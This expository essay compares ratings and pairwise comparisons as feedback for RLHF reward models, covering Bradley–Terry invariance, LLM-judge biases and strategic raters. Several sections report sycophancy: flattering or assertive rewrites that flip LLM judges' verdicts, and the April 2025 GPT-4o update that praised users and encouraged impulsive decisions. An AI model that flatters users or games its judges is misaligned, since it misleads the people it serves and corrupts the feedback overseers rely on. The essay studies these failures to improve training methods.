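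Fisher, Robie and colleagues (2019), in *Criterion-related Validity of Forced-Choice Personality Measures*, scored a commercial test with both simple scoring and a Thurstonian model for 613 employees in 11 sales and marketing samples. They had fitted the model to data from another 12,018 people. Simple scores correlated with job performance at 0.38, after corrections for unreliable performance measures and for the restricted range of people in the samples. The Thurstonian scores correlated at 0.00. Simple scoring did better in ten of the 11 samples.

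Fisher and colleagues point out that every block in this test contained statements pointing in the same direction, so the choices gave little information about anyone's absolute level. That explains why the model might do no better than simple scoring, but not why it did so much worse, since both used the same choices. Part of the loss came from combining traits. The model's scores for the traits relevant to a job were positively correlated, so each added less new information to the total. But in most samples the model's scores for individual traits also predicted performance less well. Perhaps success in these jobs depends on which trait dominates in a person, which is what ipsative scores measure.

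The result shows that a model can accurately describe how people choose and still produce scores that are useless for a particular purpose. It covers only one test, which its publisher had designed for simple scoring, and samples of 15 to 114 employees who had little reason to fake, so it doesn't show that the model fails on tests built for it.

### The constant that no comparison can reveal

In RLHF, the prompt takes the place of the person. When raters only compare answers to the same prompt, they don't record how good those answers are overall, just as Chloe's comparisons of her own traits don't record her high overall level.

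Adding a constant to both answers' scores leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, and the constant can be a different one for every prompt. Take any reward model r and add a number b(x) that is the same for all answers to prompt x:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+b(x)$$

The new model's probability that answer A beats answer B is

$$\sigma\big(r'(x,y_A)-r'(x,y_B)\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_A)+b(x)-r(x,y_B)-b(x)\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B)\big)$$

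Both models give every comparison in the data the same probability, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are safe to mix. Two good answers might deserve scores of 2 and 1, and two answers that would both poison the user might deserve −5 and −6. Because the scores differ by 1 in both pairs, the Bradley–Terry model expects raters to choose the higher-scoring answer 73 percent of the time in each.

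A reward model trained on comparisons still gives every answer a score, but no rater has checked the level of that score. It depends on the network's starting weights and on what the network learned from other prompts. Wang and colleagues found that the scores of their best comparison-based reward model ran from −33.5 to 2.65 on a standard benchmark. They caution that such a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Scores from their models trained on ratings mostly stayed between 0 ("not helpful") and 4 ("perfectly helpful").

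Comparisons also lose strength of preference, because each one records which answer a rater prefers but not by how much. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the gap from how often raters agree, and treats near-unanimous choices as strong preferences. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that raters can agree about trivial things. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. If 99 percent choose the better answer in both cases, the model assigns both a gap of 4.6. Most data sets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so they don't show how often raters agree on it.

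### When the missing information matters

The constant b(x) doesn't affect the choice among several answers to one prompt, since it raises or lowers all their scores equally. It also doesn't affect the main step of RLHF. Adding b(x) to the reward adds the average of b(x) over the prompts to the quantity that training maximises. Training affects the language model's answers but not which prompts users send, so it can't change that average.

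The constant that comparisons leave undetermined matters when a developer needs a threshold. A system that should refuse whenever its best answer is harmful needs a way to determine whether that answer is acceptable, and a reward model trained only on comparisons can at best identify the least bad candidate. The same problem arises when a developer wants to keep only good answers as training examples, or to find out whether a model is worse at medical questions than at cooking questions, because each comparison within a topic produces one win and one loss regardless of how good the answers are.

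Strength matters in more situations. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions express the same preferences between whole language models exactly when

$$r^{(1)}(x,y)=a\,r^{(2)}(x,y)+b(x),\qquad a>0$$

The constant b can vary from prompt to prompt, but the multiplier a must be the same for every prompt. A developer who misjudges how much improvements on one prompt are worth relative to improvements on another can therefore pick the wrong model.

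They prove with an example that comparisons cannot prevent this. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a medical prompt and model 2 gives the better answer to a request for a poem. One developer cares mostly about medicine and another mostly about poetry, but they agree on which answer is better for each prompt. The developers' comparisons are therefore identical, so any algorithm that uses only comparisons must choose the same model for both, which will be the wrong choice for one of them.

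This trade-off arises because training changes weights that all prompts share, so a language model cannot give the best answer to every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons during a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but for 27 percent of the prompts it ended higher than it started.

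Even for a single prompt, a system can need to know how strong preferences are if the outcome is uncertain. *ResponseRank* gives the example of a system choosing between a safe, mediocre action and a risky one that is usually good and occasionally catastrophic. Knowing that good beats mediocre and mediocre beats catastrophic does not settle the choice.

### Weak majorities and strong minorities

When raters disagree, comparisons also don't show who has more at stake. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), even with one prompt and two answers, two populations can produce identical comparison data when a different answer would be better for each population's welfare. This holds unless the probability of choosing an answer rises linearly with the strength of preference.

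For example, suppose everyone in one population slightly prefers answer A to answer B, with a utility gap of 0.4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A wins 60 percent of comparisons. In a second population, 80 percent of people prefer A with a gap of 1.1 and choose it 75 percent of the time. The other 20 percent prefer B with a gap of 10 and almost always choose it. A again wins 60 percent of comparisons, but the average gap in this population is 0.8 × 1.1 − 0.2 × 10, or about −1.1, so B would do more good overall.

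Because the S-shaped curve flattens out, once people are nearly certain to choose B, caring even more about it cannot change their choices. A developer who knows which rater made each comparison, and has many comparisons from each, could discover that a fifth of the raters always choose B, but not whether the gap is 10 or 100.

Any method that uses only comparisons must therefore sometimes lose welfare, and the paper derives a lower limit on this loss in the worst case. It also proves that an existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this limit. This method searches for a language model whose answers no other model can beat more than half the time. A developer limited to comparisons can thus reduce the loss by choosing a better algorithm, but can't eliminate it.

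### Asking what an improvement is worth

Economists commonly measure the strength of a preference by asking how much someone would pay. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such judgments by asking raters what they would pay, from a fixed imaginary budget, to replace the worse answer with the better one. In one case with a high value, 6.34, the worse answer to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error message. In another, with a value of 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly and the better one was more formal. Raters reported that these judgments took about 6 to 10 percent longer than plain comparisons.

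The researchers first tested whether the extra information helps by using pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for raters to say which model they preferred overall. Training on the payments favoured the preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, while DPO on plain comparisons did so in 83 percent.

They then trained a chatbot on each kind of data. On new prompts, both versions favoured the better answer about equally often, 51.6 percent of the time with payments and 51.1 percent without. When each prompt was weighted by how much raters would pay, the figures were 56.7 percent with payments and 52.8 percent without. Where the answers differed only in style, plain comparisons did better, with 66.7 percent to 55.6 percent. This pattern would be expected if payments focus training on the mistakes that raters care about most. The gains are modest, and the researchers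 could not directly measure which of the fully trained models people preferred.

Differences in raters' leniency cancel out of these payments, but differences in the spread of their judgments do not. If one rater would pay $10 for a medical correction and $1 for better style, and another would pay $1 and 10 cents, the first would dominate the training data. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each rater's values by that rater's standard deviation, which makes the two raters' values identical. This is right if the second rater just tends to give smaller numbers, but wrong if they have less at stake. The method is designed to serve one developer's preferences across many prompts, and after this correction it cannot weigh a minority's strong preferences against a majority's weak ones.

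### Smaller additions to a comparison

Allowing ties is the simplest way to record strength of preference, since a tie marks the gap as small. Raters differ in how readily they call a tie, as the students judging chatbot answers did. An option to reject both answers restores some information about their overall quality, but it also lets differences in leniency affect the data again, because a strict rater will reject more pairs than a generous one.

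A strength scale also records larger gaps, but raters use it unevenly too. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters agreed only moderately on the six-step scale (weighted kappa of 0.49).

Developers can also estimate how strong a preference is without asking the rater. People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger, so a rater who takes 1.2 seconds over one pair and 2.3 over another probably felt more strongly about the first. But some raters are quicker than others, and long answers take longer to read. *ResponseRank* therefore compares times only within a group, such as one rater's judgments, and uses only their order. The reward model then learns to give larger gaps to the faster choices. In tests with simulated raters, the method matched the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy with 61 to 83 percent as much data. The response times were also simulated, and the language model tests used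 agreement between raters instead, so the results don't show how well real response times would work.

Comparing some of the answers to each prompt with a fixed anchor, such as a standard refusal y₀, can recover the missing level without ratings. The difference r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) does not change when b(x) is added to both terms, so comparisons can determine it. An answer that beats the refusal 73 percent of the time scores 1 relative to refusing, and one that beats it 27 percent of the time scores −1. Both poisonous answers about cleaning products would score below zero.

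A rater's leniency cancels out here, as in any other comparison, so using a refusal as the anchor does not bring back the errors of a rating scale. But the comparison only shows whether raters prefer an answer to a refusal. Any edible recipe is better than a refusal, so a high score on a cooking prompt and a high score on a medical prompt need not mean equal quality. When every rater prefers an answer to a refusal, the comparison also doesn't usefully measure how much better the answer is. And raters who dislike refusals in general will make every answer look more acceptable than it is.

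### Collecting both formats: HelpSteer2-Preference

The most direct remedy is to collect both comparisons and ratings, as Wang and colleagues did. Three to five raters compared the answers in most pairs and could also declare neither answer valid.

For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar preferences. They dropped the 10 percent of pairs on which those three were still far apart, and another 22 percent whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs and raised the weighted kappa from 0.49 to 0.88, as expected when most of the disagreement is removed. They also discarded the verdicts that neither answer was valid, which were the only comparison data that recorded absolute quality.

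Ratings and comparisons mostly agreed. The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the preference between them. But when the ratings were equal, raters still had a consistent preference for one answer in 45.5 percent of cases.

Wang and colleagues then trained versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model's score is the percentage of prompts for which it ranks the better answer higher, averaged over four categories.

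| Training data and method | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, strength as a required gap | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then winner only | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then strength as a required gap | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then strength as a weight | 93.7 |
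| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

The best model trained on ratings and the best one trained only on comparisons differ by 0.3 points, too little to favour either format. Discarding the strength of preference made a larger difference, lowering the comparison model's score by 1.2 points. Giving more weight to pairs with stronger preferences improved the score, but requiring a wider gap between the two responses' scores in those pairs did not.

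Combining the formats worked better than either alone. The researchers first trained a model to predict helpfulness ratings and then continued with weighted comparisons, which raised its score from 93.0 to 93.7. Extra training alone probably does not explain the gain, because continuing with either of the other two comparison methods did not raise the score. Finally, the researchers used extrapolation, moving the model's weights further in the direction they had shifted during training on comparisons. The resulting model ranked first among more than 140 reward models in October 2024.

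When Wang and colleagues used this reward model for RLHF, the choice of training algorithm made a far larger difference. Before RLHF, the language model scored 55.7 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts on which an LLM judges the responses. It scored 85.0 after training with one algorithm and 58.6 after training with another.

RewardBench tests only whether a reward model can order two answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change that order, so the benchmark could not have shown the main advantage of ratings, however large. Wang and colleagues recommend comparison-based models for RLHF, where a small gain in accuracy counts, and rating-based models for filtering training examples, where a developer needs a cut-off that means the same thing for every prompt. Such a cut-off is only as stable as the raters' standards, so developers who use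 one also need to correct for raters' severity and drift, which comparisons make unnecessary.

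## Flattery, confidence and length: biases that depend on the answer

Collecting ratings alongside comparisons recovers the information about overall quality that comparisons lack, but it does not remove a bias that favours one answer over another, because that bias affects both formats. The choice of format matters for this kind of error only if raters give flattery, confidence or length more weight in one format than in the other.

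### Adding flattery to the losing answer

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using LLM judges instead of people. The judges were four open models, a small and a large one from each of the Llama and Qwen families. Each judge first assessed pairs of answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on subjects from mathematics to writing. Another language model, instructed to leave the content unchanged, then rewrote the answer the judge had ranked lower to make it more assertive, long-winded or flattering. The judge assessed the pair again, and the researchers counted a flip if it now preferred the rewritten answer.

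One question describes passengers getting on and off a bus and asks how many boarded at the terminal. The correct number is 38, but the original answer gives 15. The assertive version calls it "indisputable" that 15 people boarded, and the flattering version thanks the user for an interesting problem before giving the same wrong number. Neither change should affect the verdict of a judge that evaluates correctness.

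When comparing, the judge saw the two answers in both orders and could call a tie. When rating, it scored each answer on its own from 1 to 7. Comparisons flipped in 34.9 percent of cases for flattery, 35.5 percent for assertiveness and 35.2 percent for long-windedness. The corresponding figures for ratings were 9.7, 9.0 and 9.3 percent. The large judges did no better than the small ones.

The table also shows how often the judges called a tie in a separate experiment, in which both answers were equally good.

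| Judge | Flips, comparing | Flips, rating | Ties, comparing | Ties, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33% | 9% | 2% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 9% | 3% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38% | 10% | 7% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32% | 9% | 7% | 88% |

The flip rates are suspiciously similar for three such different features. Some of the original answers came from weak models, and the newer model that rewrote them may have improved their prose whatever the intended tone. If so, some of the flips were reasonable responses to better writing. Testing neutral rewrites of the same answers would show how many.

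The effect was large enough to change a leaderboard. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and recalculated the ranking. The three models climbed considerably in the ranking based on comparisons, while the one based on ratings, which the researchers converted into wins and losses, changed less.

### How much of the difference comes from ties

Ratings may have flipped less often only because a coarse scale hides small biases. Suppose a judge values the losing answer at 4.4 and the winning answer at 5, and rewriting the losing answer to add flattery raises its value to 5.2 in both formats. The comparison flips. On a whole-number scale, however, the losing answer's score rises from 4 to 5, which only ties the winning answer. The researchers don't count a tie as a flip, because the judge does not prefer the rewritten answer. To flip the ratings,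 the flattery would have to add at least 1.1 points, enough for the score to round up to 6.

The tie rates in the table come from a second set of 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions, such as using bullet points or including a certain keyword. A program can check whether an answer follows such instructions, so the researchers knew the right verdict. They told the judges to assess only whether the answers followed the instructions. When both answers followed all three and differed only in tone, ratings tied in 85 to 93 percent of cases and comparisons in 2 to 7 percent.

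A tie is the right verdict here, so ratings did better on this test. But an answer that follows every instruction probably scores close to the maximum of 7 even without flattery, so flattery can't raise its score much. The number of exact ties is also surprising. Tripathi and colleagues describe each rating as an average of the seven possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. Two different answers should rarely get exactly the same average, unless the researchers rounded it or the judge put nearly all the probability on one score.

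They do not report how often ratings tied on MT-Bench, or what they did with pairs that had already tied before the rewrite. The pairs most likely to flip in a comparison are those with close answers, which are also the most likely to get equal scores. In PersEvalBench, LLM judges gave equal ratings to 36 percent of pairs, about the same share that flipped here when the judges compared. A similar share of ties on MT-Bench could hide most of the flips.

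Another of their experiments makes it unlikely that ties are the whole explanation. The two large judges assessed an answer that followed all three formatting instructions against one that broke at least one. When the tone was neutral, the judges usually identified the better answer in both formats. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, but the accuracy of ratings hardly changed. Comparing led the judges to overlook faults that they caught when rating, and they could not have caught these faults if the ratings had been too coarse to register them.

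*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on LLMBar-Adversarial, a benchmark of 319 pairs in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other looks impressive but doesn't follow it. The test allowed fractional ratings so that two answers would seldom tie. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which each judge identified the better answer. In the last column, the judge first assessed each answer separately, then compared the two with those assessments in view.

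| Judge | Rating | Comparing | Assessing separately, then comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 49% | 71% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 86% |

GPT-3.5's 36 percent is below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so it usually chose the impressive wrong answer. Ratings were more accurate for every judge, but the advantage shrank from 16 points for GPT-3.5 to 2 for GPT-4o. All five models date from 2023 and 2024, and the format may make no difference on this test for a stronger judge. On ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, where nobody had designed an answer to deceive, comparisons agreed with human verdicts more often than ratings did for four of the five judges, by at least 5 points. Comparing seems to make a judge more sensitive to small differences of every kind, which improves its verdicts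 when those differences reflect quality and worsens them otherwise.

Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations judges gave for 100 wrong comparisons. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the answer it chose but gave that fault too little weight. The improvement in the last column of the table is consistent with this underweighting. Asking for separate assessments while both answers were in view raised accuracy by less than 3 points for five of the six judges tested this way, so most of the gain came from assessing each answer before seeing the other.

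### Confident and flattering answers judged by people

People do not necessarily share the biases of LLM judges. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) had people and LLM judges compare the same pairs of answers. They wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and had a language model write a flattering and a plain answer to each. Both answers had been rewritten, so polish alone should not have favoured the flattering one.

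Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the flattering answer about half the time. Three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it 75 to 85 percent of the time. With only 100 pairs, the figure for people could be off by 10 points in either direction. But the gap between people and the LLM judges is too large to be due to chance, so a flip rate measured with LLM judges cannot replace one measured with people.

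People make serious mistakes about confident answers when giving ratings. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, a second group marked errors, and a third scored how assertive each answer was. More assertive answers tended to get higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68.

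That correlation does not prove a bias, because better answers may sound more confident. The researchers therefore checked roughly 50 to 60 answers in each style for factual errors themselves and compared their results with the crowdworkers'.

| Style | Answers in which crowdworkers found a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
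| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The confident answers contained the most errors, and the crowdworkers found the fewest in them. The cautious answers were more accurate partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers checked small samples, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the crowdworkers clearly found fewer errors in the kinds of answers that contained more.

The experiment did not ask people to choose between answers, so it cannot show whether confidence would have swayed them more or less if they had. The ratings were also not fully independent, because raters saw and scored two answers at a time. Under the instructions Tripathi and colleagues gave their judges, each answer would have appeared alone.

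In *Peering Through Preferences*, 13 raters scored single answers and 13 others compared the same answers in pairs. The paper reports that the two formats disagreed on 59.4 percent of 500 pairs. Most of these disagreements involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other. The formats favoured opposite answers in 14.2 percent of pairs and the same answer in 27.3 percent, so when both produced a winner, they contradicted each other about a third of the time. Some of that is ordinary disagreement between people, since nobody used both formats.

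According to the paper's abstract, people rated dense answers higher but favoured accuracy when comparing. Ratings would then be more open to a superficial feature, the reverse of the pattern in LLM judges. However, two of the paper's examples suggest the opposite. In the first, which asked for a fill-in-the-blank question written under strict rules, most of the people comparing chose the longer, livelier attempt, and one called the alternative "kind of boring". The people rating gave the longer attempt 2 out of 7 because it broke nearly every rule, and gave the other attempt 4. In the second example, everyone comparing two summaries of a text about a video game series chose the more detailed one. The people rating scored it slightly lower than the other, and one noticed that it simply copied the original text.

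A few examples cannot establish how people behave in general, but these resemble what Jeong and colleagues found in LLM judges. They cite psychology research from the 1970s in which people choosing between complex options often simplified the task by looking at only some of the information. A rater comparing two answers may do the same and pick the one that looks richer, whereas a rater with one answer can check it against the instructions.

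Neither format showed a length bias in this data. The chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and longer answers did not get higher ratings. But the researchers capped answers at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so the result is weak evidence about the long answers that current chatbots give.

The same paper also shows why asking more raters can't easily settle which format is more biased. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 candidate answers. Human evaluators judged these picks against answers from an older model. When the evaluators compared answers, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1 percent of the time and the rating-trained model's picks won 39.2 percent. When they rated answers instead, the rating-trained model's picks did slightly better. Evaluation in either format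 thus favours answers selected with that format, so an impartial test needs a standard outside both, such as a fact the researchers can check.

### Agreement with the user in comparison data

Sycophancy also includes agreeing with users when they are wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of whether human comparisons reward this. It used 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic data set, in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model predicted the crowdworkers' choices from those labels.

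The predictions were right 71.3 percent of the time, about as often as those of a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers also had an advantage.

In a second experiment, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the user with an explanation and one that agreed persuasively. They usually preferred the correction, but did so less reliably when the misconception was harder. These raters had no stake in the false belief, so vanity cannot explain their mistakes. They had no internet access and sometimes could not tell which answer was true.

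In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user is often right. They used a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it, across tens of thousands of answers. The table gives the share of pairs in which the more agreeable answer won minus the share in which it lost, in percentage points. Chatbot Arena is the former name of Arena.

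| | Anthropic's data set | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compares the answers | Crowdworkers imagining they are the user | The user | Raters from five countries |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

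In many pairs, both answers agreed with the user equally. When they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59 percent of the time in the first two data sets and 52 percent in the third. This preference is weaker than one would expect if human feedback simply taught models to flatter, and part of it is a justified preference for answers that accept true claims.

The last row of the table is the most worrying. When Arena's visitors made a moral or interpersonal claim that called for correction, they strongly preferred answers that endorsed it. Raters in the Community Alignment project, which samples people from different countries to study how their values differ, leaned slightly towards the correction. All three data sets consist of comparisons, so the format cannot explain this difference. But the prompts, models and instructions also differed, so the data do not show how much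 of the difference comes from having users judge the answers to their own questions.

### Thumbs and the GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released model involved ratings. After the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the model praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Two days after finishing the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

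OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and given it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI says that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. It has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

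Comparisons might not have prevented the problem. OpenAI's usual test on a small group of users, which includes side-by-side preferences, also had favourable results. In both formats, users were judging answers to their own questions, and a reply that praises an idea can please the user who had it.

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help if users come to regret following flattering advice, but it would not help with users who never find out that the advice was bad.

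### Pairs that differ only in tone

Desirability matching would leave a reward model with no evidence about how flattering answers compare with plain ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues avoid this problem by adding training pairs that have the same content but differ in one superficial feature, and labeling the plain version as the winner. These pairs give the reward model direct evidence that the feature should not increase the reward.

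In a sample of 2,500 ordinary training comparisons, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5 percent of the time when only one of the two answers had one, and they chose the answer with more jargon 54.4 percent of the time. These preferences may be reasonable, since a well-organised answer is often better, but a reward model can learn to value the list itself. On controlled pairs, the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

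The extra training roughly halved the average difference between how often reward models and people chose the version with the feature, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. It had a smaller effect on individual choices, with conflicts between the models and the human majority falling from 39.4 to 32.5 percent of controlled pairs. Performance on RewardBench stayed about the same. Training a model to always prefer the plain version can offset an average bias, but it cannot teach the model when a list or a technical term is useful.

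The method works with ratings too. A developer can give both versions of an answer the same score, which teaches the reward model to ignore the feature instead of penalising it. With comparisons, the developer can do the same by labelling the pair a tie.

### Correcting for style

Developers can also leave the pairs as they are and estimate how much a feature affects raters. Public leaderboards do this by adding style terms to the Bradley–Terry model, a method that Arena calls style control:

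$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(r_A-r_B+\sum_k \beta_k\,(f_{k,A}-f_{k,B})\Big)$$

Here f is the amount of a feature in an answer, such as its length or number of headings, β is how much that feature sways voters, and r is the score after correcting for this effect. On a leaderboard, each language model has one r for all its answers, so votes on many answers let the method separate r from the effect of the feature. Sharma and colleagues' analysis has the same form but leaves out r and explains each choice entirely by features.

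Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.5, but B is 100 words longer and raters add 0.8 for every 100 words. Raters then vote as if B were better by 0.3. If the model correctly estimates the length bonus β at 0.8 from other pairs, it removes the bonus and puts A ahead by 0.5.

But longer answers may also be better. If every extra 100 words adds 0.3 of real quality on average, and r does not capture it, the estimate of β will be 1.1 instead of 0.8. The correction then puts A ahead by 0.8 and penalises B for useful content. Votes alone cannot separate the two effects, as Zilinskas and colleagues found when they analysed the French voting site. A developer would need outside evidence, such as the controlled pairs above, to measure how much voters like length for its own sake.

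Sycophancy is even harder to correct this way. Length is easy to count, but whether agreement is sycophantic depends on whether the user is right. Figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that raters favour agreement with valid factual claims, as they should, but in some data sets also with invalid moral ones. A single term for agreement would penalise a model for agreeing with a user who is right. The correction needs a separate term for unwarranted agreement, and estimating it requires someone to determine first which claims are false.

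Ratings can be adjusted the same way, by subtracting β times the feature from each score. Style correction therefore favors neither format, although ratings also need a correction for severity.

### Asking about accuracy separately

A developer can ask raters whether an answer contains factual errors before asking which answer they like, but this does not help if raters judge the facts by the tone. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers this kind of question and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, yet the crowdworkers found errors in only 2.2 percent of confident answers.

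The raters' general impression of a response also influenced their answers, which is another case of the halo effect. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a response that belonged to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although the researchers had told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

Raters who had answered separate questions about specific errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than did raters who judged only overall quality. A checklist can make raters give more weight to accuracy, but only for errors they can find. Hosking and colleagues suggest training a selected group of raters and giving them incentives. Paying raters for the time to check each claim would probably help too, since the study's crowdworkers earned 60 pence for assessing a pair of answers on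 the whole list of errors.

The choice of questions can introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model with an LLM judge whose grading criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, the model wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with criteria that played those values down. The researchers had looked for values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions. A developer who adds a question about warmth should still check whether it rewards agreement.

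Assessing each answer separately before comparing them combines an individual check with the sensitivity of a comparison. Jeong and colleagues tested this method only with LLM judges, and it requires an extra assessment of each answer. With human raters, a developer could have a different person check each answer for errors, then give the notes to whoever compares the answers. This would keep the attractive answer from influencing the check on the plain one.

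### Raters who are not being flattered

The most direct protection against flattery is to have someone other than the person being flattered judge the answer. A stranger gains nothing from hearing that a user's business idea is brilliant. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the opinions in the questions were not the participants' own, which may be why they showed no preference for flattering answers. A developer could test this explanation by having both the user who asked the question and a stranger judge the same answers.

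Strangers have weaknesses too. As the misconception experiment showed, they can fall for a persuasive false answer when they know too little about the subject. They also lack the user's context. If someone describes a quarrel with a sister, an outside rater can't tell whether the sister behaved badly, and may mistake justified sympathy for flattery or the reverse. For questions of taste, the developer may want to learn the user's own preference rather than a stranger's.

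A developer can use thumbs ratings and user votes to learn whether an answer was clear, relevant and in the right tone, and ask independent experts whether it should have agreed with the user. When the two groups disagree, the developer has to decide whose judgment to follow. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update. It has since committed to blocking a release over such concerns even when the results from users look good.

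## Raters who misreport to steer the model

The users who liked the GPT-4o update before its release were probably sincere. Other raters may prefer one answer but say they prefer another because they want to change the finished model, for instance to promote a political view or an employer's product.

A procedure is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. Raters can then tell the truth without guessing how others will answer. Whether a procedure is strategyproof depends on the feedback format and the aggregation rule, both of which the developer chooses. The format limits which false reports a rater can give. The rule combines all the reports into one result and determines how much a rater can achieve with a false report.

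### One exaggerated rating

Suppose five raters score an answer from 1 to 5. Their honest opinions are 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and the developer uses the average, which is 4.2. The first rater thinks that is too high and reports a 1 instead of a 3, which lowers the average to 3.8. The two raters who gave a 5 can't raise their scores to offset this, because 5 is the top of the scale.

If the developer uses the median (the middle value) instead, the result is 4 both before and after the lie. The first rater can report 1, 2, 3 or 4 without changing it, and a report of 5 would raise it to 5, even further from what the rater wants. A false report can only move the median away from the rater's own opinion, so nobody gains by lying as long as each rater wants the result to be as close as possible to that opinion. The raters use the same scale in both cases, so the protection comes entirely from the aggregation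 rule. It also needs an honest majority, because if three of the five raters report a 1, the median is 1.

Raters can't exaggerate the strength of a preference in a comparison, because someone who slightly prefers answer A and someone who strongly prefers it can both only report "A". If there are just two answers and the majority decides, the procedure is strategyproof, since voting for the answer a rater likes less can only help that answer win. Averaging ratings of the same two answers is not strategyproof. A rater who honestly gives A a 4 and B a 3 helps A more by reporting 5 and 1. But a developer who has both ratings from each rater can get the same protection by keeping only which answer each rater scored higher and letting the majority decide.

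### Comparisons played against each other

With three or more answers, raters can gain by misreporting comparisons too. Suppose three raters prefer A to B and B to C, while two others prefer B to A and A to C. Every rater compares all three pairs, and the developer chooses the answer with the most wins.

| | Honest reports | Two raters misreport |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3–2 | 3–2 |
| A against C | 5–0 | 3–2 |
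| B against C | 5–0 | 5–0 |
| Total wins for A | 8 | 6 |
| Total wins for B | 7 | 7 |
| Total wins for C | 0 | 2 |

When everyone is honest, A comes first with 8 wins to B's 7. In the last column, the two raters who like B best pretend to prefer C to A. A drops to 6 wins, so B comes first with 7. If only one of the two had lied, A and B would have tied at 7.

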